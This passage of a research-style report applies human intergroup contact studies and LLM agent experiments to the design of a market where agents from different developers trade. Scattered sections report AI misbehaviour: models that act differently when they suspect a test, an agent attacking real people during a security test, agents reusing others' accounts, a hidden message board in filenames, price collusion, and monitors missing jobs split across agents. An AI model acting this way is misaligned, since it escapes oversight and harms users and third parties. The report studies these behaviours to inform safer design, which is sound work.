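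Lowe's review suggests that the effect of contact is generally weaker beyond the people met. In experiments that measured both, the effect on how people treated the whole group was 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations smaller than the effect on outcomes that included the people they had met. This estimate rests on only a dozen comparisons, half of them from programmes that combined contact with something else. The cricket players traded and made friends with men from other castes on other teams, but there was no evidence of change beyond their own village.

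Pettigrew and Tropp came to the opposite conclusion in 2006. *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* reports that they found better attitudes usually extended to the whole group, and even to groups that had taken no part. But few of their studies assigned contact at random. People who like outsiders in general will report both more friends in a group and warmer feelings towards the rest of it, so better attitudes would seem to have spread even if contact had changed nothing. The randomised comparisons are more convincing, though there are fewer of them.

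### Whether people should notice each other's group

Psychologists disagree about how to make good feeling toward one member of a group spread to the rest. Marilynn Brewer and Norman Miller argued that people should get to know one another as individuals, so that group membership stops seeming like a useful way to sort people. Rupert Brown and Miles Hewstone argued that membership has to stay noticeable, because a Christian who thinks of a Muslim teammate only as a good goalkeeper has no reason to think better of other Muslims. He has to remember that the goalkeeper is Muslim and see him as typical instead of an exception.

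Some evidence supports the second half of that argument. In one experiment that Lowe cites, researchers encouraged British football fans to think of the player Mohamed Salah as typical of Muslims, and the results supported the idea that typicality helps. Many recent field experiments instead avoid drawing attention to groups, because participants might otherwise guess what the researchers want to hear. That could be one reason their effects spread so little.

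The number of outsiders a person meets might also matter. Half the programmes in Lowe's review introduced each participant to only one outsider. Lowe and colleagues tested this by having Hindus work for six days either with the same Muslim or with a different Muslim each day. Keeping the same partner was better for creating social and business ties, but only rotating partners changed what Hindus believed about Muslims in general. Neither arrangement changed how they behaved towards Muslims in general. If agents responded as people do, an operator would face the same trade-off between stable pairs and rotating partners.

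It isn't obvious that an operator should want experience to spread. Lowe points out that someone who thinks the members of a group are all alike will read too much into a single meeting. Contact may help that person most by showing how much the members differ, so that they generalise less. For example, a good deal with one Birch agent is a poor reason to trust another that has twice delivered damp paper.

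The operator of an agent market can also hide model families and give each agent a permanent record, an option football leagues don't have. An Alder agent then doesn't need to carry over goodwill to other Birch agents, because it can't tell which agents are Birch. Brown and Hewstone's argument matters when the family has to be visible, perhaps because a customer's security rules exclude some developers. Good experience with one agent might then carry over to others with the same label, but so might bad experience.

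### Agents that meet a labelled stranger

Chen tested how agents treat strangers. After ten rounds of play, Chen added a line to each agent's log saying that two newcomers had joined, one in each group, and that neither had dealt with anyone yet. The agent then divided points between the newcomers and could keep some for itself. On 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, agents favoured the newcomer with their own label more when they had a history of play. For gpt-4.1-mini, that history added 3.49 points of favouritism when the agent was dividing points between strangers, almost as much as the 3.77 it added when the agent already knew the recipients.

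So the effect of an agent's history carried over to strangers much more fully than the effect of contact did in Iraq. But the agents carried over favouritism, because this test followed ordinary play in which most models had favoured their own side. Fair treatment might carry over in the same way, since agents copy even-handed behaviour among those they know. Introducing the newcomers after an even-handed script would test this.

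Labels mattered less when agents knew the individuals. In another script, members of each group generally favoured their own, but one member of the agent's group never gave the agent more than 2 points out of ten, and one outsider always gave it at least 8. With the labels hidden, the 11 stronger OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, by margins from 1.3 points (gpt-4o) to 8.9 (gpt-5.6-terra). The four smallest OpenAI models still favoured the stingy member of their own group, gpt-4.1-mini by 4.3 points. Two of the three Claude models clearly favoured the outsider, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was close to neutral.

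Showing the labels weakened the effect of the record. Without labels, gpt-4.1 and gpt-4o had favoured the generous outsider, but with labels they again favoured the stingy member of their own group, by 0.5 and 1.4 points. For mid-sized models like these, following Brown and Hewstone's advice could make an outsider's good record count for less.

Agents that changed groups showed the same difference between strangers and acquaintances. Chen had agents stay in their group in some versions of events and switch groups in others. Those that switched then chose between two strangers, one from the old group and one from the new. On 14 of the 15 models, they favoured the stranger from the new group, by 9.8 points on gpt-5.6-terra. Yet on five models, including gpt-5.4 and gpt-6-astra, they kept rewarding old companions who had treated them well. Even with a shared label, newcomers on 11 models received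 about 1 point, while established members received about 9. An honest Birch agent that has just entered a market could therefore do badly because it has no record.

When a tournament winner shared the prize, agents treated the winner better, but they treated the rest of the group hardly any better. gpt-5.6-terra gave nothing to a winner who cheated, but 5.6 points to one who cheated and then shared the prize. This looks like the limit Mousa found, but the winner who shared belonged to the agent's own group. Chen's result therefore doesn't show whether a generous Birch agent would improve how an Alder agent treats other Birch agents.

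### Learning from one's own side

People may change how they treat strangers more readily when members of their own group persuade them. In an experiment in Chennai that Lowe describes, people choosing someone to deliver groceries were 32% less likely to hire a transgender worker than another worker. The discrimination disappeared when people first discussed hiring with two neighbours they knew. Most of what the neighbours said about transgender workers was favourable, and it persuaded people without any contact with those workers. Such conversations could presumably increase discrimination where hostile opinions were more common.

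Door-to-door canvassers in Florida asked residents to see things from a transgender person's point of view, and tolerance rose by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Some of the canvassers were transgender, so the researchers could compare the effect of the conversation with the effect of meeting a transgender person. In Lowe's reanalysis, meeting a transgender canvasser added about 0.1 standard deviations at the first follow-up and had no clear effect after that.

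A programme in Nigeria worked with whole communities of farmers and herders. In ten communities, mixed committees spent $27,000 on projects such as boreholes, while organisers held public forums and trained local leaders in mediation. Five other communities had no programme. After 18 months, farmers and herders had better attitudes toward each other in the ten communities than in the five, and herders were more likely to visit the farmers' markets. Most residents did not take part, so the researchers attribute the effect to a change in what people saw as normal. Fifteen communities is a small sample, and the study can't show which parts of the programme caused the improvement.

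These results fit Chen's finding that agents copy what they have seen their own group do. An Alder agent deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar Birch seller might therefore learn more from seeing other Alder agents trade fairly with Birch sellers than from its own good experience with one of them. To test this, the operator could have some Alder agents make ten good deals with a single Birch seller, and have others read a log in which ten Alder agents each traded fairly with a different Birch seller. The operator would then count how many fair offers each set of Alder agents accepted from unfamiliar Birch sellers.

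## Where findings about people probably fail for AI agents

The case for contact rests on studies of schoolchildren, army recruits and cricketers, and it applies to Alder and Birch agents only as far as they resemble those people. They probably differ in at least six ways. Some of these differences would make contact work less well than the human studies suggest and others would make it work better, so an operator can't correct for them just by expecting a smaller effect.

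Experiments on language models avoid that problem, but an agent may be repeating accounts of such experiments from its training data, or responding to cues about what the experimenter wants.

### Feelings, memory and learning

In people, contact seems to work largely by reducing anxiety and increasing empathy. There is little sign that agents start out anxious about other groups. Abdurahman and colleagues had to insert feelings of threat into their agents' memories. If an Alder agent has no anxiety for a joint delivery to relieve, the delivery will improve its treatment of Birch agents less than the findings about people suggest.

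Agents' reports of their feelings are also a poor guide to what they do. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, after another group attacked theirs, no gpt-4.1 agents said they would leave, but all of them paid to leave once they had the chance. On three models, most agents that had changed groups said they still preferred the old group but gave their points to the new one. Much of the research on people relies on questionnaires, and using them on agents could mislead an operator in either direction.

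Contact can only have a lasting effect on someone who remembers it. Many agents start each task with no memory of earlier ones, so an Alder agent may have forgotten a good Birch partner by the next order. For such agents, the findings about people overstate how long goodwill and grudges last. If the operator gives agents a full log, the findings may instead understate it, because a log doesn't fade as people's memories do. In Chen's experiment, two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds, and fifteen uneventful rounds followed. Over those fifteen rounds, the average attachment of gpt-4.1 agents to their group recovered only from −2.5 to −2.1 on a scale from −6 to +6.

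People also change their minds one at a time, whereas a developer's update can change every copy of an agent overnight. Anthropic asked teams of up to 80 agents to build a fantasy game together in 12 hours. With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 teams proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview teams completed most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 team completed most of its changes while its agents worked on the same files. These differences came from replacing the model, not from agents gradually learning to work together. Findings about people therefore understate how suddenly relations between Alder and Birch could improve or break down, and a successful trial might be a poor guide to how agents will behave after the next release.

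### Names that come off

Groups of agents are probably easier to dissolve than groups of people. A cricketer in Lowe's leagues had the same caste from week to week, and the other players still recognised him, but an agent's owner can copy it, rename it or give it a new persona between two deals. Most of Chen's agents favoured strangers from their new group as soon as they had changed labels.

Reputation is less reliable among agents that can change names or be copied. Since Chen's agents mostly gave little to newcomers and nothing to known cheats, a cheat would lose nothing by returning under a new name, while an honest agent would lose a lot. A hundred copies of one honest agent could also all claim its record without having earned it, a problem with no human equivalent. Experiments in which people keep one pseudonym throughout will therefore overstate how well records deter cheating among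 agents.

### When copies make the same choice

Researchers usually treat people as separate individuals whose mistakes mostly cancel out, but copies of one model often make the same mistake. Anthropic describes agents that independently gave their first piece of work the same name. It also describes a writers' workshop in which several agents, in several runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though they had no guidance on what to write about. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built one of the same two kinds of program and ran into similar problems, even though they could talk to one another.

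Choosing the same title is harmless, but other identical choices did harm. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same moment, which sharply reduced their total reward. In another test, agents shared a system that could handle a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests.

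Suppose each of 50 Alder agents has a 2% chance each day of refusing fair Birch offers. If they decide independently, about one refuses each day, and Birch sellers hardly notice. If they all decide alike, none refuse on 98% of days and all 50 refuse on the other 2%. The average number of refusals is the same, but when the agents decide alike, the market occasionally stops. Human findings therefore understate the risk of a sudden split. A trial with 50 copies of one agent also provides much less evidence than a trial with 50 people.

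Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than this, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models. But Alder agents that read the same market news could still react the same way.

### Working for somebody else

The men in the Kaduna study were dividing their own money, but an AI agent spends its principal's, and that principal may be competing with the firm another agent represents. Contact between the agents can't remove that rivalry, so evidence from people acting for themselves will overstate how much contact helps. Such evidence also makes generosity look better than it is for agents, because a generous agent gives away its principal's money.

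However, quarrels between agents may be easier to end than quarrels between people. In Anthropic's server fights, copies often made peace once they understood one another's instructions, and some left written apologies. A principal can withdraw an instruction in a minute, but no one could make people in Kaduna forget the riots.

### Which human patterns appeared in agents

Some human patterns do appear in agents. People tend to turn against a group that betrays them, and so did agents on all fifteen OpenAI models in Chen's experiments. Chen measured attachment by subtracting how strongly an agent identified with the other group from how strongly it identified with its own, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Attachment fell by 3 to 9 points when an agent's own group mistreated it, and by about half as much when the agent only watched a fellow member being mistreated.

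Agents' shame over a group member's cheating also lasted longer than their pride in a member's success. When a member won a tournament, agents' pride in the group rose on 8 of the 15 models. When a member cheated, it fell on all 15, and on 14 of them at least 96% of agents gave up a point to disavow the cheat publicly. After three uneventful rounds, the shame remained, but the added pride had faded on every model except gpt-6-astra. Part of the difference arises because agents on the strongest models had already given the highest pride rating the questionnaire allowed. Willingness to give up a point also varied by developer. All the agents on Claude Haiku 4.5 did so to disavow the cheat, compared with 12% on Sonnet 5.5 and none on Opus 5.5.

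People often judge a member of their own group more harshly than an outsider for the same offence, which psychologists call the black sheep effect. Chen's agents didn't show this effect. Those running on o3 and several older or smaller models gave a cheat from their own group 1 to 4.3 points more than a cheat from outside. If Alder agents behaved like this, an operator couldn't count on them to discipline Alder cheats.

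Tajfel and Turner's social identity theory also predicts that members of a poor group will move to a richer one if they can. Chen created three groups with unequal wealth and made agents 2,304 offers to switch groups for free. On eight models no agent accepted, and on six others at most 10% did. Agents in the poor group usually said they stayed because its members had returned their support. An invitation from the richest other group worked much better on some models, attracting 93% of gpt-4o agents and all gpt-4o-mini agents. On six other models, including gpt-5.4, it attracted at most 3%.

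Anthropic found that AI agents can share another human weakness, which could affect joint jobs. When people discuss a decision, they tend to repeat what everyone already knows and neglect facts that only one of them has. Anthropic gave groups of four agents shared facts that pointed to the wrong choice, and gave each agent private facts that pointed to the right one when the group combined them. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups using other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Splitting the information for a delivery so that Alder knows the addresses and Birch knows the stock would force them to cooperate, but it could also lead to bad deliveries.

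### Whether agents are repeating the textbook

Language models are trained on the research that experiments with AI agents imitate. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that what looks like social behaviour may therefore be recall. They were criticising an experiment in which agents met in pairs and each picked a letter. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Whole populations eventually settled on one letter, and the experimenters concluded that a convention had emerged spontaneously.

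Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's instructions to 14 models and asked what the game resembled, what to do after a match and how it would end. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that repeating a successful choice was best. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge. The results would look the same whether the agents were coordinating as people do or reproducing what their training text contained about how people play such games. Disguising the letters probably wouldn't separate the two explanations. Researchers would need an entirely new game or control over the training text.

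Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defend their experiment. The models they questioned all answered as if they were playing against one partner. The models recommended keeping to the first successful letter, which would have made agreement across the population harder because different pairs start with different letters. Recall of the usual ending also doesn't explain how small groups of agents that insisted on another letter could overturn an established convention. But they accept that recall may spoil some experiments. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. When they asked models about their choices in that game, most attributed them to published research.

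Favouritism between arbitrary groups is more like the ultimatum game than the letter game, because Tajfel's result is famous and gives a model a definite outcome to copy. Copying is therefore a serious worry for studies that only attach a label and count points. It is much less of a worry for Chen's reversed script, which led agents to do the opposite of what Tajfel found.

The reversed script can't rule out the simpler explanation that the model continues whatever pattern is in its log. That explanation would be a poor account of group identity, but the distinction matters less to an operator, since agents would probably continue the patterns in a market's log too.

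### Experiments that give the answer away

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) makes a broader criticism. Its September 2026 version audits 576 language-model simulations of social behaviour, from 350 papers, against six requirements. Agents should differ from one another, interact directly, keep memories, receive no instructions that produce the result, and not recognise the experiment. Researchers should also compare the outcome with data on real people. Of the studies, 91.1% broke at least one requirement, and only 14 met all six.

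The requirement about recognition matters most here. Given the studies' instructions, six recent models correctly identified the purpose in 65.2% of cases. The figure was about 77% for studies of cooperation, reciprocity and trust, which are the closest to the donation game. Older models averaged 50.8% in an earlier pilot with 39 papers, so models may become less suitable as subjects as they improve.

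The researchers then repeated five experiments with the faults removed. In one, agents had reportedly spread fake news because of confirmation bias, but their instructions had told them to show that bias. Without the instruction, the share of agents that believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. In another, agents had reportedly followed a crowd, but they did so less when they had to work out the others' opinions from a discussion instead of reading a count. But one of the five results, on how social networks grow, held up.

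The most relevant of the five studies tested whether agents sort themselves into camps, as people do when they treat an enemy's enemy as a friend. A stable pattern of this kind emerged in 60.7% of groups of three when the instructions listed every friendship and enmity, and in 34.4% when agents had to infer the relationships from conversation. Agents often noticed that two of their friends were enemies and stayed friends with both. Making the experiment's purpose harder to recognise reduced sorting by 26 percentage points, and giving agents varied backgrounds reduced it by 14 points. Experiments with obvious labels and rivalries may therefore exaggerate how readily agents form camps.

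The audit mainly criticizes claims about people, so part of it doesn't apply to how agents themselves behave. Its criticism of written summaries is also weaker for a market, where agents would read logs. Chen's finding that agents copy what a log contains is therefore closer to market conditions than it seems, but it may not hold where agents learn about each other only by talking.

### Agents that suspect a test

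An agent can behave differently in an experiment without recognising that particular experiment. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, warns that several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on this work, adds that in 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

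A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a stricter measure from Anthropic, which looked inside the model for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a specific choice. Anthropic found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

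Telling a model that its task is part of a benchmark can change its behaviour a lot. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but cut Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls them tentative.

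Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and a correct description had the opposite effect from an incorrect one. In an experiment on groups, an agent's guess about what is being measured may therefore matter more than its suspicion that it is being tested. An agent that thinks the experiment measures bias could divide points equally, while one that thinks it measures loyalty could favour its own side.

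The fairest models in Chen's study, gpt-6-astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, might have split points equally because they recognised a test of bias. But both favoured their own group after reading a log in which everyone else did, and an agent trying to look unbiased would presumably not have done so. Their even splits are still weak evidence of how they would behave in a market.

Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes nothing is real. An agent that sabotages Birch because it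 thinks the market is a simulation could also mistake a real market for a simulation.

### Selection in simulations and in markets

The evolutionary models depend on how behaviour spreads, not on feelings, and behaviour probably spreads differently among AI agents. In the simulation by Whitaker and colleagues, individual agents copy high earners. Developers retrain AI models for many purposes besides earnings, and customers may choose an agent for its price or speed. When a developer changes a model, all the agents that run on it change together.

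The timescale doesn't carry over either. Prejudice became established within 10,000 generations, which would take 2,500 years if each generation were a new model and developers released four a year. But an update that made every Alder agent prejudiced at once would skip the stage at which a few prejudiced mutants have to survive among unprejudiced neighbours. Agents that copy what they read in a log could change even faster.

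The payoffs differ too. In the donation game, refusing an outsider immediately saves the donor 7, and any penalty comes later through its reputation, while refusing a fair sale in the paper market costs the principal 20 right away. Firms that noticed would have a reason to drop agents that did this. The simulations therefore probably overstate how easily prejudice would spread through ordinary trade. They fit better where one agent asks another for a favour, such as spare computing time.

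### Findings that need the least psychology

The results about incentives depend least on human psychology. If Birch agents can't find out which Alder agent refused to help them, that agent keeps what it saved by refusing and loses nothing, whether or not it has feelings or a lasting memory. The argument requires only that agents, or the people who train and choose them, come to favour whatever strategy benefits the agents most. The finding that separate registries can turn one error into a series of refusals also depends little on human psychology, as long as agents follow their own registry.

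The claims that depend most on human psychology are that pleasant contact improves attitudes and that the improvement extends to strangers. Two other findings come directly from agents. Anthropic observed that incompatible tasks cause fights between them, and Chen found that they copy their group, though on weaker models this effect can disappear when the wording changes.

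## Protocols and incentives the evidence supports

The safest rules to adopt first are those that should work even if agents are quite unlike people. The operator of the paper market would therefore settle conflicting instructions and keep reliable individual records before pushing Alder and Birch agents to deal with each other more often. Every rule burdens the firms that use the market, and a dishonest agent could exploit any of them.

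### Someone to settle conflicting instructions

Agents have less reason to fight over a pallet if the operator has already given it to one of them. The operator could keep a list of claims on anything that only one agent can have, and require agents that later discover a conflict to stop and refer it to a named arbitrator. The arbitrator should consult the principals, because some agents in Anthropic's server fights made peace by abandoning their users' instructions. Those fights and the Robbers Cave camp are the main evidence for this rule. The evolutionary models provide no evidence for it, because none includes two tasks that can't both succeed.

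Giving each pallet to whoever claims it first would favour the fastest agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest an auction based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's work on fair shares. Every user gets the same amount of a special currency, and agents spend it on the shared resources that matter most to their users. Suppose two firms each receive 100 credits a month, and one pays 60 for Friday's recycled paper. It then has 40 left for the month, while the other still has 100. The outcome passes Dworkin's "envy test" if neither firm would swap its purchases and leftover credits for the other's.

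An agent that exaggerates how urgent an order is would have less left to bid later. But a firm could register under ten names to get ten budgets. Tomašev and colleagues would require proof that each account belongs to a different person, for example through an iris scan. A market for firms could use company registration numbers instead. Tomašev and colleagues also accept that better agents will bid more skilfully and that the auction excludes anyone who has no agent.

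Human arbitrators couldn't keep up with thousands of agents, so Tomašev and colleagues propose a three-tier system. Software monitors the market and flags suspicious activity. Automated adjudicators can then freeze an account or a transaction while they gather evidence, and human experts decide the hardest cases. A freeze could delay an innocent firm's delivery, and an agent might falsely report a clash to hold up a rival. The operator could discourage false reports by charging for baseless complaints.

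### Records that an agent can take elsewhere

Evolutionary models and experiments on people and language models support judging agents by their own conduct. An agent that works in several markets would need a record of that conduct it can take with it.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials, which are digital certificates with a signature that exposes tampering. For example, a marketplace signs a certificate stating that a seller completed a sale, and the seller's agent stores it. A buyer's agent in another market can then check the signature and needs to trust only the marketplace that issued the certificate.

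A seller that stores its own certificates can leave out the bad ones, so each certificate should give dated totals, such as 48 good deliveries out of 50. Buyers also choose which issuers to trust. If Alder agents trusted only Alder's marketplace and Birch agents only Birch's, each family would have its own registry, and separate registries are enough to produce favouritism in Nakamura and Masuda's model. The marketplaces would need to share one set of facts and one appeals process. When one agent refuses another, the marketplaces should also record the refused agent's standing, so that nobody loses standing for turning away a known cheat.

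A seller that cheats could still discard its record by returning under a new name, but a deposit would discourage this. A seller that takes 100 for a pallet and delivers nothing gains 100, compared with 20 from an honest sale. If the market always catches cheats and they lose their deposits, a deposit of more than 80 makes cheating less profitable than an honest sale. If it catches only half of them, the deposit has to be more than 160, which is a lot for a small firm on its first sale.

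Agents can also use other agents' identities, or build false records by trading with accounts that have the same owner. Anderson reports that during AISI's security test, copies of Mythos 5 used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. The operator should therefore link each record to a principal accountable for it.

Records reveal who buys from whom. Zero-knowledge proofs could partly solve this problem by letting an agent prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A seller could prove that it delivered 95% of its orders on time without naming its customers, and a buyer could prove that it can afford a pallet without disclosing its budget. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest using a fresh proof each time, so that observers can't link an agent's dealings. That protects users from tracking, but it could also prevent buyers from recognizing a seller that has cheated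 before.

### When to show who made an agent

The operator should usually hide an agent's developer from its trading partners but not from auditors. Lee's agents showed no bias when labels were hidden, and Claude Opus 4.8 gave more purchasing money to partners labelled as Opus, regardless of which model they actually were.

Agents may reveal their group membership themselves, though. In Chen's experiment, 79% of gpt-6-astra agents gave up a point to display their group's badge after a member of the group won a tournament, and none did so otherwise. A market would have to remove such badges, and sellers could still signal their group with code words in their product descriptions.

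If the operator hides which developer built each agent, buyers can't avoid a developer whose agents all share a fault. The operator could address this by certifying agents for particular abilities, such as reading delivery addresses correctly. If a customer's security rules exclude a developer, the operator could filter out that developer's agents before any offers reach the customer's agent.

Giving agents other information may make a label matter less. In Chen's experiment with rich and poor groups, favouritism on gpt-4.1-mini was 4.0 points when agents could see one another's wealth and 6.7 when they could not. Seeing wealth reduced favouritism even when all the agents had equal amounts, so it may have led them to think about money instead of teams. Poor agents favoured their own group more than rich agents did (5.5 points against 1.2 on gpt-4.1).

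An operator shouldn't copy this by publishing bank balances, because sellers could charge rich buyers more. A delivery record might have the same effect and would be more useful to a buyer, but no experiment has compared the two.

### A fair start and a shared log

The market should open with fixed pairs of Alder and Birch agents trading publicly at 100, because language models tend to copy the behavior shown in a log.

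A fixed price prevents some trades that would benefit both sides. At a price of 100, a buyer that values a pallet at 120 can't trade with a seller whose cost is 105, even though they could gain 15 between them. An agent could behave well until the controls end and then start cheating, so the operator should assign some partners at random for as long as the market runs. Since an update can change every copy of a model at once, the operator would also need to repeat the fair start after a major release.

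The operator could publish a log of successful deals for every developer to learn from. In the simulations by Whitaker and colleagues, copying from the whole population lowered prejudice at every mixing rate. There is less evidence from people, but the discussions in Chennai suggest that people can learn from members of their own group to treat outsiders better. Nobody has tested AI agents with a log drawn from several developers.

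If the log of successful deals ranks sellers by profit, the top entries might come from sellers that fixed prices, and other sellers would learn to do the same. The operator should include a deal only if the customer also benefited.

If a log accepts free text, agents could use it to leave each other messages. In the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent used filenames in a compromised package manager as a hidden message board, according to Anderson. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. Limiting log entries to fixed fields for the date, the product and the quality of the delivery would make this harder. Even then, developers may refuse to contribute because the log would help their rivals.

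### Minimum mixing and joint jobs

Designers should introduce records before setting a minimum rate of mixing between groups, because without records, more mixing can make refusing outsiders advantageous. No study supports a particular minimum for real agents.

When one group is larger than the other, the same minimum share of cross-group deals may not work for both. Suppose there are 90 Alder agents and 10 Birch agents, and each makes the same number of deals. Even if the Birch agents deal only with Alder agents, at most one in nine Alder deals (about 11%) can be with Birch agents, so the Alder agents couldn't all meet a 20% minimum.

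Instead of setting a quota, the operator could charge a lower fee on sales between the families and assign perhaps one order in ten at random. The random orders would also let the operator see how agents treat partners they didn't choose, which it can't learn from ordinary trading figures. Agents would gain nothing by selling the same pallet back and forth to collect the discount, as long as the fee stayed above zero. However, some of the random partners would be worse for users than the ones their agents would have picked.

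Joint jobs have more support from studies of people, particularly the cricket leagues and the factory in West Bengal, than from studies of agents. The main difficulty is how to reward the agents for them. If two agents split a saving equally, each gets only half of what its own work adds. A step that costs an agent 15 and saves 25 is worth doing, but the agent would receive only 12.5, so it has a reason to skip the step.

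Payment by contribution avoids that problem but gives agents a reason to claim credit they haven't earned. Tomašev and colleagues describe a system that passes credit back along a chain of helpers. If one agent answers a customer with help from a second, which relied on a third, all three receive a share based on how useful their work was. It is difficult to design a measure of usefulness that agents can't inflate.

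They also propose "mission economies", in which agents earn by advancing a public goal. Their suggested pilots include running a city's delivery vehicles and sharing water among farms. These missions are much like Sherif's superordinate goal, but they add a market. They note critics' complaints that organisers of such missions pick winners in advance and that progress on one goal can set back another.

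### Which rules invite collusion

Several of these rules could help competing sellers to keep prices high, as public listings did in Anthropic's pricing game. The other risks are inferences from how price agreements work:

| Rule | How it could help colluders | What the operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Auctions for scarce goods | Bidders take turns and keep their bids low | Compare bids with earlier ones for similar goods |
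| Individual records | Sellers can identify and punish anyone who undercuts them | Record deliveries and refusals, but not prices |
| Hidden developers | Hardly at all, and copies may find it harder to recognise one another | Tell auditors which sellers share a model |
| Fixed opening price | Sellers have an obvious price to return to | Change the price from day to day |
| Shared log | Sellers copy high prices | Leave prices out |
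| Minimum mixing | Competing sellers meet more often | Count only sales between buyers and sellers |
| Joint jobs | Competing sellers get a private channel and a common profit | Pair firms that don't compete |

Joint jobs between rivals are the riskiest, because they give the rivals both a motive and an opportunity to collude. The best safeguards are an arbitrator who answers to the principals, a monitor from another model family and regular checks on what customers pay.

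Checking agents one at a time isn't enough. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues in which this kind of monitoring missed harmful jobs that several agents had split between them. A single seller that won't go below 115 may just be bargaining hard, and an auditor would have to look at all the sellers together to see a cartel. Anderson also warns that using another language model to penalise bad behaviour during training may teach agents to hide it, if the behaviour still earns a high reward.

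Tomašev and colleagues would let the law treat a coordinated group of agents as a single body accountable for its actions, like a company. That makes sense for sellers that have fixed prices together. Extending it to every agent from one developer would punish honest agents for what others did and recreate the problems of a group reputation.

### After an agent has done wrong

Some agents will cheat even in a well-run market. Chen tested what repairs the damage after two members of an agent's own group have mistreated it. In the next round, depending on the version of the experiment, nothing happened, the two apologised, they returned the points they had taken, or the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. Doing nothing worked worst, and a public reprimand worked best on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models.

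By round 30, attachment to the group, on a scale from −6 to +6, had reached these levels on five of the models:

| Model | No action | Apology | Points returned | Public reprimand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | −2.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.3 |
| gpt-5.2 | −2.4 | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | −1.3 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| gpt-6-astra | −3.2 | −2.1 | −2.0 | −0.9 |

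The reprimand restored the agent's loyalty to its own group but did not make peace between groups. On gpt-5.6-terra, favouritism at round 30 was 2.3 points with no action, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the offenders returned the points and 9.3 after a reprimand. After the reprimand, the most successful repair, agents gave almost everything to their own side. On the strong models, victims still gave the offenders almost nothing.

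A useful follow-up would have an Alder seller cheat a Birch buyer and other Alder agents publicly reprimand the seller. The researchers could then measure how the buyer treated the rest of the Alder family. The outcome is hard to predict. A hostile bloc could also publicly reprimand members that trade fairly with outsiders.

Agents seem to follow their group's position on misconduct. When a member cheated in a tournament and the rest of the group excused it, the share of agents that paid to disavow the cheat fell by 56 to 81 percentage points on gpt-4.1, gpt-4o and o3. On o3, only 8% still paid. An operator therefore can't leave discipline to each group, because a group that excuses cheating by its members may also deter those that would have objected.

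Another remedy is to let agents leave their group. Chen tested this in societies of three groups, where agents could pay to leave. On 13 of the 15 models, no agents left when nothing had gone wrong. On 14 of the 15, between 92% and 100% paid to leave after their own group mistreated them. When there were only two groups, agents under attack from the other group almost never said they would leave, since they could only join their attackers. Agents that seem loyal may therefore be staying only because they have no better group to join.

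An Alder agent can't leave its developer, but its principal can switch developers or markets. Portable records make this easier, because a firm that leaves doesn't have to start again as an unknown. A third, neutral marketplace would also give firms somewhere to go if the first two became hostile to each other.

A bloc could use easy exit to recruit. A standing invitation from the third group attracted 24% to 80% of agents that nobody had mistreated, compared with 1% to 7% without an invitation. The three Claude models almost never accepted an invitation from a richer group. The operator could let agents change trading circles freely but ban deals that depend on refusing everyone outside the new circle.

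### What current protocols provide

Agent2Agent (A2A) is the main open standard for agents from different companies to work together. Its first stable version came out in March 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back it and that it already runs in finance, supply chains and mobile phones. Public use is patchier. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) counted 65 organisations that publish the file other agents need in order to find theirs, and standard software could read only ten of those files.

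That file is called an agent card. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that it gives the agent's name, provider, skills and address. Another agent reads the card, sends a task and follows its progress until the receiving agent completes, rejects or fails it. The sender doesn't learn the receiving agent's model, memory or plans. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists this as a goal, along with letting agents discover each other's abilities and manage shared tasks.

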